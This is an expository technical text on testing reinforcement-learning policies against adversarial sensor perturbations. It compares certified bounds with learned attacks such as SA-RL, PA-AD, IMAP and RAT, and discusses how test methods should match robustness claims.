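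For a game with scores from 0 to 3, the expected score is the sum of the probabilities of scoring at least 1, at least 2 and at least 3. The program uses the formula to lower each probability, then adds up the results. The probabilities are estimated from test episodes, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. Kumar and colleagues use 10,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, which gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points that covers all the probabilities at once. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead formulates finding the lower bound on the mean return directly as an optimisation problem.

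The proof holds even if the adversary can see everything that has happened so far and save its budget for important moments, such as when the ball in Pong approaches the paddle. It also covers policies that have memory or use continuous controls. When the agent acts on several recent frames, the proof assumes that the adversary can alter each frame only once, as it arrives.

The certificate applies only to the noisy policy, not to the same network with the noise switched off. It also limits the adversary's total budget over an episode, whereas the standard tests limit the perturbation at each step. On Hopper, an adversary that shifts all 11 coordinates by 0.075 for 1,000 steps uses a total of 0.075 × √11,000, or about 7.9. To keep B/σ at 1, the noise would need a standard deviation of 7.9. If normalisation gives each sensor a standard deviation of about 1, that noise would almost completely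 obscure the readings. Kumar and colleagues report a related limit on Pong, where the certificates do not scale to a full game. Their main test ends after the first point, typically about 100 steps.

CROP assumes that each step's perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at most ε. Over H steps the combined length is at most ε√H, so these certificates also weaken as episodes get longer. Wu and colleagues derive three bounds.

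The expectation bound takes the noisy policy's average return and subtracts √(2/π) · (J_max − J_min) · ε√H/σ, where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. On Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, it subtracts 33.5 points when ε√H = σ, so even a noisy policy that always wins 21–0 would have a certified return of only −12.5.

The percentile bound is much tighter. It bounds the median return under attack from below by a lower percentile of the unattacked returns, Φ(−ε√H/σ). At ε√H = σ this is the 16th percentile, so if 84 per cent of the noisy policy's unattacked episodes score at least 15, the median under any allowed attack is also at least 15, apart from sampling error. At ε√H = 2σ it is the 2nd percentile. With 10,000 test episodes and 95 per cent confidence, the method stops working at about ε√H = 3.4σ, because the sample is too small to estimate such a low percentile.

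For the absolute bound, the victim averages its action values over many noisy copies of each reading and picks the action with the highest average. These averages change slowly with the reading, so the program can calculate how large a perturbation would have to be before each alternative action becomes possible. It then follows every possible action through the simulator, as the absolute worst-case reward does, and repeatedly raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible. Pruning and stored results shorten the search, but in the worst case the computation still grows exponentially with the dimension of the state.

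### Published pairs of bound and attack

In a few episodes, the attacked return exactly equals the certified bound because the attack provably cannot change any of the policy's decisions, so both equal the natural return. The table shows Atari results from Oikarinen and colleagues at a perturbation budget of 1/255, averaged over 20 runs.

| Agent | Game | Actions provably fixed | Return under PGD | GWC |
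|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | Freeway | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| SA-DQN | Pong | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| SA-DQN | BankHeist | 97.6% | 1,237 | 1,197 |
| SA-DQN | RoadRunner | 60.2% | 44,300 | 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | Pong | 89.4% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | RoadRunner | 99.4% | 44,445 | 45,770 |
| RADIAL-A3C | BankHeist | 71.8% | 975 | 852 |
| Ordinary A3C | Pong | 0% | 21.0 | −21.0 |

In the top two rows, the attacked and certified returns are equal, so we know the worst-case return of those test episodes at this attack budget, unless rounding hides a rare uncertified action.

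SA-DQN on RoadRunner is the opposite case, with a return of 44,300 under PGD and a GWC of 0. Even PA-AD left an SA-DQN agent's return far above 0 at this budget. Loose intervals probably explain most of the difference, but a stronger, undiscovered attack remains possible. For RADIAL-DQN on the same game, GWC is slightly above the return under PGD. This isn't evidence of a mistake, because GWC is not a lower bound and sampling error could also explain the difference.

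Return certificates from smoothing are reported mainly as curves. Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training methods and attacked the smoothed policies with PGD. The attacked returns were consistently at or above the certified ones. Over a wide range of budgets, the absolute bound equaled the attacked return, so the worst-case return at those budgets is known exactly, as it is with full certification. The bounds were far more useful on Freeway than on Pong, where the absolute bound was above zero only for little noise and small budgets. Some training methods had the same return under PGD but very different certificates, so testing with PGD alone would have ranked them as equals.

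Kumar and colleagues used an attack that saves its budget for steps where changing the action would reduce the return most, according to the victim's own value network. It did much less damage to the smoothed policies than the certificate allows for, and they say it is unclear whether the certificate is loose or the attack is weak. Their proof that the bound is tight shows only that some combination of environment and policy reaches it, and Pong and CartPole may be far from that combination. The certificates are still useful on those two tasks, because the smoothed policies' guaranteed return exceeds what undefended policies kept under an actual attack.

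### When an attack beats the certificate

An attacked return should not be lower than the certified bound for the same victim, budget and measure of return. If it is, and sampling error doesn't explain the difference, there is a fault in the code, the budget or the assumptions. Comparing the two is therefore a useful check on both the certificate and the attack.

If an attacked return falls below the certified bound, the tester should first check whether sampling error could explain the difference. Suppose a certificate guarantees a win rate of 74 per cent and an attack leaves 70 per cent. Over 100 games the standard error is about 4.6 points, so the shortfall of 4 points could easily be chance. Over 1,000 games the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the same shortfall needs another explanation. If the attack was the strongest of many, the tester should also rerun it on new episodes.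 The certificate should be recomputed from a new sample too, because a certificate at 95 per cent confidence may be wrong in one case out of 20.

If the shortfall remains, these are the likeliest causes:

- **Different victims.** The certificate is for the smoothed policy, but the attack ran with the noise switched off, or with a different σ.
- **Different budgets.** The certificate uses an ℓ2 limit for the episode, and the attack used a limit per coordinate at each step. The attack may also add its perturbation before normalisation while the certificate assumes it comes after.
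- **Different returns.** One figure is discounted and the other isn't, the episodes have different lengths, or the tester compared a bound on the median with a mean.
- **A random environment.** CROP's absolute bound and the absolute worst-case reward need an environment that always responds in the same way. Random events can lead to states that the search never visited, and so can a different starting position.
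- **A bound that isn't sound.** The program used a gradient search where the proof needs an upper limit, or it certified each state at 95 per cent confidence and treated the whole search as equally certain.

For certificates built from single decisions, the tester can find the fault without statistics. The program replays an attacked episode and checks whether the victim's output at each true state is within the certified interval or list of actions. If an output falls outside, then at that step either the perturbation exceeded its budget or the bound is wrong. If every output is inside, the error lies in how the program combined the bounds on single decisions into a bound on the return.

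An attacked return at or above the certified bound proves little, since a bound of 0 in a game without negative scores will hold whatever the attack does. The comparison is most informative when the two values are close. Testers can bring them closer by using a very small budget or a short episode.

### Reporting a wide gap

The attacked return will often be far above the certified bound. For example, the policy that wins 95 per cent of its games has a guaranteed win rate of 36 per cent at B = 2σ. If the strongest attack tested lowers its win rate only to 93 per cent, the worst-case win rate is somewhere between 36 and 93 per cent, apart from sampling error. The report should give both figures rather than their midpoint, because nothing suggests that the true value lies halfway between them.

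The tester should report what limits each end of the gap. The upper end is limited by the attack search, so the tester should state which attacks and how many adversaries were used, and whether longer training still lowered the return. The lower end may be limited by loose intervals, too few test episodes, or a theorem that has to cover much harsher environments. Some of these limits are easy to test. If a tighter relaxation or ten times as many episodes raises the certificate a lot, the old gap came largely from the calculation.

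It also helps to report budgets for a fixed requirement. The policy in the example is certain to win at least half its games up to B = 1.64σ. If the weakest attack that pushes it below half needs B = 4σ, the requirement fails from 4σ, and it is unknown whether it holds between 1.64σ and 4σ. A developer who expects sensor errors of at most σ can use that result despite the wide gap.

Smoothed policies also need their natural return reported with the noise on. More noise allows a larger certified budget but can make the policy worse at its task. The agents tolerated σ up to 1.0 on Freeway, while Wu and colleagues recommend 0.01 to 0.03 for almost all methods on Pong. A certificate that guarantees 90 per cent of a poor natural return may be less useful than one that guarantees 60 per cent of a good one.

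The report should state that the lower end of the range for worst-case return is unknown when no useful certificate exists, as is the case for most deterministic MuJoCo policies at the usual perturbation budgets.

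## Whether the strongest adversary is the right test

When no useful certificate exists, testers judge a policy by how it performs against the strongest adversary they manage to train. Critics of this standard argue that no real attacker has such powers, that the worst case is too rare to be worth preparing for, that some attack budgets make a task impossible for any policy, and that a low return is not the same as harm.

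### What a real attacker knows

An observation adversary sees the true state and can alter every reading, and PA-AD also uses the victim's weights. Liu, Deng and colleagues point out in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (2024) that a real attacker may have to get past well-protected sensors, which would limit how often and how strongly it can interfere. They add that optimal attacks are hard to learn, so an attacker with little computing power will probably learn a weaker one.

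A worst-case test also covers weaker attackers, because the adversary is allowed to report the true state at any step. If a policy's worst-case return is 3,000, its return is at least 3,000 under an attacker that alters one reading in a hundred, or one that has only a blurred view of the state. The test can be too strict for these attackers but not too lenient. An attacker could also plausibly have access to the true state, since one who controls the link between a sensor and the policy receives the real reading before replacing it.

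SA-RL does not need the victim's weights, only the ability to run the victim and observe its reward. An outsider may not be able to observe even the reward, because developers often add terms to it during training, such as a penalty for large motor commands. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces an attack that uses neither the weights nor the training reward. The adversary observes only the true state and whether the victim succeeds, for example by running far enough.

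Such a signal gives the adversary little to learn from, so the attack, called IMAP (intrinsically motivated adversarial policy), adds a bonus for exploration. It comes in four versions, which reward the adversary for:

- making the victim visit as wide a range of states as possible
- reaching states that earlier versions of the adversary did not reach
- luring the victim towards a chosen state, by default its starting position
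- behaving differently from earlier versions of itself

The two versions that reward coverage measure how unusual a state is by its distance from similar states in the adversary's records. An optional rule reduces the weight of the coverage bonus when the adversary gets worse at its main task.

Zheng and colleagues attacked publicly released WocaR-PPO policies and gave SA-RL the same success signal for comparison. The table shows their results beside earlier ones from Liang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, in which SA-RL used the training reward. The IMAP column shows results for the strongest of IMAP's four versions.

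| Task | Natural | SA-RL, training reward | PA-AD | SA-RL, success signal | IMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 2,390 | 2,579 | 1,850 | 1,646 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 3,770 | 2,722 | 2,871 | 2,740 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 5,365 | 4,269 | 4,257 | 3,734 |

IMAP reduced the return by 54 per cent on Hopper, 34 per cent on Walker2d and 38 per cent on HalfCheetah. The abstract gives the range of 34 to 54 per cent for four tasks, but the results include no WocaR-PPO policy for Ant. On Walker2d, the victim had learned to keep its body low, and IMAP made it lean forward and fall.

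The exploration bonus explains only part of the damage. SA-RL with the same success signal came within 131 points of IMAP on Walker2d, which is about 1.4 standard errors, and IMAP had the advantage of four attempts. The bonus matters much more when the victim's own task gives a reward only at the end. In a version of Walker2d with such a reward, SA-RL lowered the victim's average score from 0.95 to 0.85 in five million steps, whereas IMAP's luring version lowered it to −0.04 in half a million.

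Oddly, SA-RL did more damage with the success signal than it had with the full training reward. Zheng and colleagues may have searched more thoroughly or measured the return differently. They report a return of exactly 0, with no spread, for an undefended policy on HalfCheetah under SA-RL, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured −660. The newer scores may therefore leave out negative returns, and comparisons with the older columns are only approximate.

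Knowing the weights can still help an attacker a lot. On Walker2d, IMAP reduced SA-PPO's return to 3,072, while PA-AD reduced it to 1,042 in tests by Sun and colleagues. A developer worried only about outsiders could reasonably rely on the higher figure, as long as the weights stay secret.

### The price of preparing for the worst

A policy trained to withstand the strongest attack may do worse when it isn't attacked. SA-PPO's natural return on HalfCheetah, for example, is about half that of an undefended policy. If attacks are rare or weak, the developer accepts the lower return in every episode and seldom benefits from the defense.

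Liu and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by training several policies and choosing among them during use. Their method, PROTECTED, picks one policy at random at the start of each episode, records the total reward, and then raises the probability of picking policies that have done well. To compensate for picking some policies less often, it divides each reward by the probability of having picked that policy. A reward of 800 from a policy picked with probability 0.25 counts as 3,200.

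The method aims for low regret, which Liu and colleagues define over T episodes as

Regret(T) = max over π of Σ [J(π, νₜ) − J(πₜ, νₜ)]

where νₜ is the attacker in episode t and πₜ is the policy that the victim used. Regret is thus the reward lost by not having used the single best policy from the start. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee slow-growing regret when the comparison includes every possible policy. With a set of K policies and episodes of H steps, each paying between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode relative to the best policy in the set is at most 2H√(K log K / T). For five policies and 1,000 steps, this is about 200 points after 800 episodes and 40 after 20,000, out of a possible 1,000.

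The set of policies must contain a good response to whatever attacker it faces. Training therefore adds one policy at a time, together with an attacker against which the new policy beats all the existing ones by as much as possible. Liu and colleagues construct an environment with two states and two actions where 20-step episodes require over a million policies. But on MuJoCo, three policies were enough to outperform the earlier defences under PA-AD.

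Their main tests used five policies. In the table, "lowest" is the lowest 50-episode average return under random noise, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL or PA-AD at the usual budgets.

| Task | Ordinary PPO, natural | WocaR-PPO, natural | PROTECTED, natural | WocaR-PPO, lowest | PROTECTED, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,390 | 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
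| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

PROTECTED loses almost no return when there is no attack, and its lowest returns are at least as high as WocaR-PPO's. Its leads on Hopper and HalfCheetah are small enough to be due to chance. Much of its lead on Walker2d also appears without an attack, which suggests that its policies are better at the task in general. PROTECTED took about twice as long to train as the earlier methods. IMAP later reduced WocaR-PPO's return on Hopper to well below 2,390, and a wider search for attacks might do the same to PROTECTED.

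Liu and colleagues also tested intermittent attacks on Ant by switching PA-AD on and off, either every 200 or 1,000 episodes or at random. PROTECTED earned a higher average reward than WocaR-PPO and PA-ATLA in all these tests.

However, adaptation needs time and feedback. The victim took up to 800 episodes to identify its best policy, so adaptation would not help if the first successful attack destroyed the robot. The victim also has to observe its true reward after each episode, so an attacker who could also falsify the reward could steer its choice of policy. A tester has to attack the whole adaptive system. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that does this by minimising the return of the best mixture of policies.

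The argument from rarity also applies only to disturbances that don't depend on the policy. Random noise may produce a dangerous combination of sensor errors once in a million steps, but an attacker who has found that combination can produce it every time.

### Budgets that leave no way to succeed

Suppose a robot has to cross a narrow bridge, and the adversary can hide the robot's position while it is on the bridge. No policy can cross reliably, so a low return shows only that the adversary's budget is too large. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue for attacks whose strength depends on where the victim is. On open ground, the adversary can blur the position readings heavily because the robot has time to recover. On the bridge, it has to attack more weakly unless the robot has another route.

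They call an attack α-reward-preserving if, for every state and action, a policy adapted to the attack can still achieve a value of at least

Q_worst + α · (Q_natural − Q_worst)

Here Q_natural is the best achievable value without an attack, and Q_worst is the best achievable value under the strongest attack in the allowed set. If these are 100 and 20, an attack with α = 0.6 must keep the best achievable value at or above 20 + 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 68. At α = 0 the strongest attack is allowed, and at α = 1 an attack may not lower the best achievable value at all.

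Nobody knows these optimal values for a large task, so Schott and colleagues estimate them. They train a critic that takes the size of the perturbation as an extra input and predicts the return of a reference policy. At each step, the program tries 40 sizes and finds the largest one that keeps the predicted return above the threshold. It then draws the size it uses at random from a distribution set by that maximum. An ordinary gradient attack determines the direction of the perturbation.

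The method is meant for training. Schott and colleagues tested it on HalfCheetah with three random seeds, limiting the Euclidean length of each perturbation. Policies trained at a fixed perturbation size did well only near that size. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, and reward-preserving training with α = 0.6 did better still, both with and without an attack. These tests used gradient attacks, so it's unclear how the policies would fare against SA-RL or PA-AD.

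The attack's reference policy is a slowly updated copy of the policy in training. If the same attack were used as a test and the victim served as its own reference, a fragile victim would face smaller perturbations than a robust one, and both would keep roughly the same share of their own range. A fair test would need one reference for all victims.

Another way to deal with an excessive budget is to compare the victim with the best that any policy could achieve. Liu and colleagues define a policy's exploitability as the highest worst-case return any policy could have, minus the worst-case return of the policy under test. Suppose a victim's worst-case return is 40. If the best possible worst-case return at that budget is 45, the victim is nearly as robust as the task permits, but if it is 95, the victim is badly trained.

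The highest return achievable at a given attack budget is usually unknown, but other policies' returns give an idea of it. Under PA-AD at the usual Walker2d budget, SA-PPO scored 1,042 and PROTECTED scored 5,803. Unless a stronger attack also defeats PROTECTED, most of the task is still achievable at this budget, so the budget alone doesn't explain SA-PPO's low return. On Hopper, where every defence loses a lot, it is harder to tell whether the losses come from the policies or the budget.

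A tester can also freeze the strongest adversary and train a new policy against it. If the victim scores 900 and the new policy scores 2,500, then, apart from sampling error, a return of at least 2,500 was achievable against this adversary and the victim's regret is at least 1,600. The new policy may be weak against an adversary trained against it, so the experiment doesn't show that 2,500 is achievable in the worst case.

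*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) defines regret differently, as the policy's own value without an attack minus its value under attack. By this definition, a robot that never moves would have zero regret, because an attack can't make it do any worse, so the measure is useful only alongside the natural return.

Regret has produced some good results as a training objective. Belaire and colleagues approximate it by adding up, over the episode, how much less an action could earn if the true state were a different one within the attack budget. In a highway driving task, a learned adversary cut RADIAL's score from 28.6 to 2.4 but lowered the score of their PPO-based policy only from 21.0 to 20.6. On MuJoCo they tested only against gradient attacks, which is weaker evidence than a test against a learned adversary.

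### Harm that the return doesn't measure

*RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An adversary that minimises the return keeps the robot away from the coins. A saboteur would rather have it walk into the bomb, but if the reward function doesn't account for the bomb, the adversary isn't rewarded for causing this. Minimising the return can even conflict with causing harm. A delivery robot that freezes earns no reward but is harmless, while one that knocks over a pedestrian and then delivers its parcel may earn nearly the full reward.

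RAT is an attack that steers the victim towards a chosen behaviour. It trains three networks together:

1. An intention policy learns the target behaviour from labels that state which of two short clips is closer to it.
2. An adversary learns perturbations that bring the victim's action distribution close to that of the intention policy.
3. A weighting network learns which states matter most for the attack and gives them more influence on the adversary's training.

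Bai and colleagues tested RAT on simulated robot arms that had learned to open and close drawers, windows and taps, and to lock and unlock doors. In one set of tests, the attack had to make the arm move an object to the wrong place, and in the other it had to make the arm do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window it was meant to open. A program supplied up to 9,000 labels per task without error, which human labellers could not do.

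The table gives average success rates over eight tasks. SA-RL and PA-AD were also used to produce the target behaviour here, with the advantage of access to its true reward function.

| Target behaviour | RAT | SA-RL | PA-AD | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the wrong place | 85% | 63% | 1% | 0% |
| Opposite of the task | 91% | 24% | 23% | 1% |

Random noise almost never produced either behaviour, so a test with noise alone would have missed the danger. SA-RL beat RAT on two of the 16 tasks, so it is worth trying both. The victims in these tests had no defence. For defended arms, Bai and colleagues report only the return, not how often RAT still produced its target behaviour. RAT led to the lowest return in just five of 16 cases.

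A tester concerned about one harmful event can reward an SA-RL adversary for causing it and report how often it happens. The rate under any allowed adversary is a lower bound on the worst-case rate. If an attack causes collisions in 30 per cent of episodes, the worst-case rate is at least 30 per cent, apart from sampling error. If there are no collisions in 300 episodes, the rate under that adversary is probably below 1 per cent, but another adversary may cause collisions much more often.

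### Matching the test to the claim

Each objection has some force against a particular use of worst-case testing. The choice of test should therefore follow from what the developer claims.

| Claim | Suitable test | Main result to report |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker within the budget can push the return below a limit | RS, SA-RL and PA-AD, with a certificate where one exists | Lowest attacked return and certified bound |
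| Outsiders without the weights cannot do so | SA-RL and IMAP | Lowest attacked return, with the attacker's assumed access |
| The policy copes with ordinary sensor faults | Realistic noise, missing readings, occasional weak attacks | Mean return and share of failed episodes |
| Nobody can make the policy do a specific harmful thing | Adversaries rewarded for causing it | Rate of the harmful event |
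| The policy is about as robust as the task permits | The same attacks on several policies | Gap to the best of them |

A security claim needs to be tested against the strongest adversary because a real attacker will look for the weakness that the tester missed. A certification claim also needs a proof. Noise is the right test for a claim about reliability, where the developer wants to know what usually happens, but not for a claim about security or certification.

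A policy that passes a worst-case test still needs noise tests, because real noise may exceed the budget. Suppose each of Walker2d's 17 readings has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025, half the usual budget. The noise on at least one reading then exceeds the budget in about 55 per cent of steps. A broken sensor that always returns zero can be off by much more.

Both kinds of claim therefore need tests at several budgets or noise levels. When Belaire and colleagues applied random noise of up to 0.15, twice the usual budget, to a PA-ATLA policy on Hopper, its return fell from 3,449 to 1,564. At the usual 0.075, Liu and colleagues list a return of 3,325 for PA-ATLA under random noise. On HalfCheetah, the two groups report different returns at the same budget of 0.15 (3,414 for Belaire and colleagues, 6,215 for Liu and colleagues), so they may have generated the noise differently.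 To find where a policy starts to fail, a tester should run the whole range of budgets with one program.
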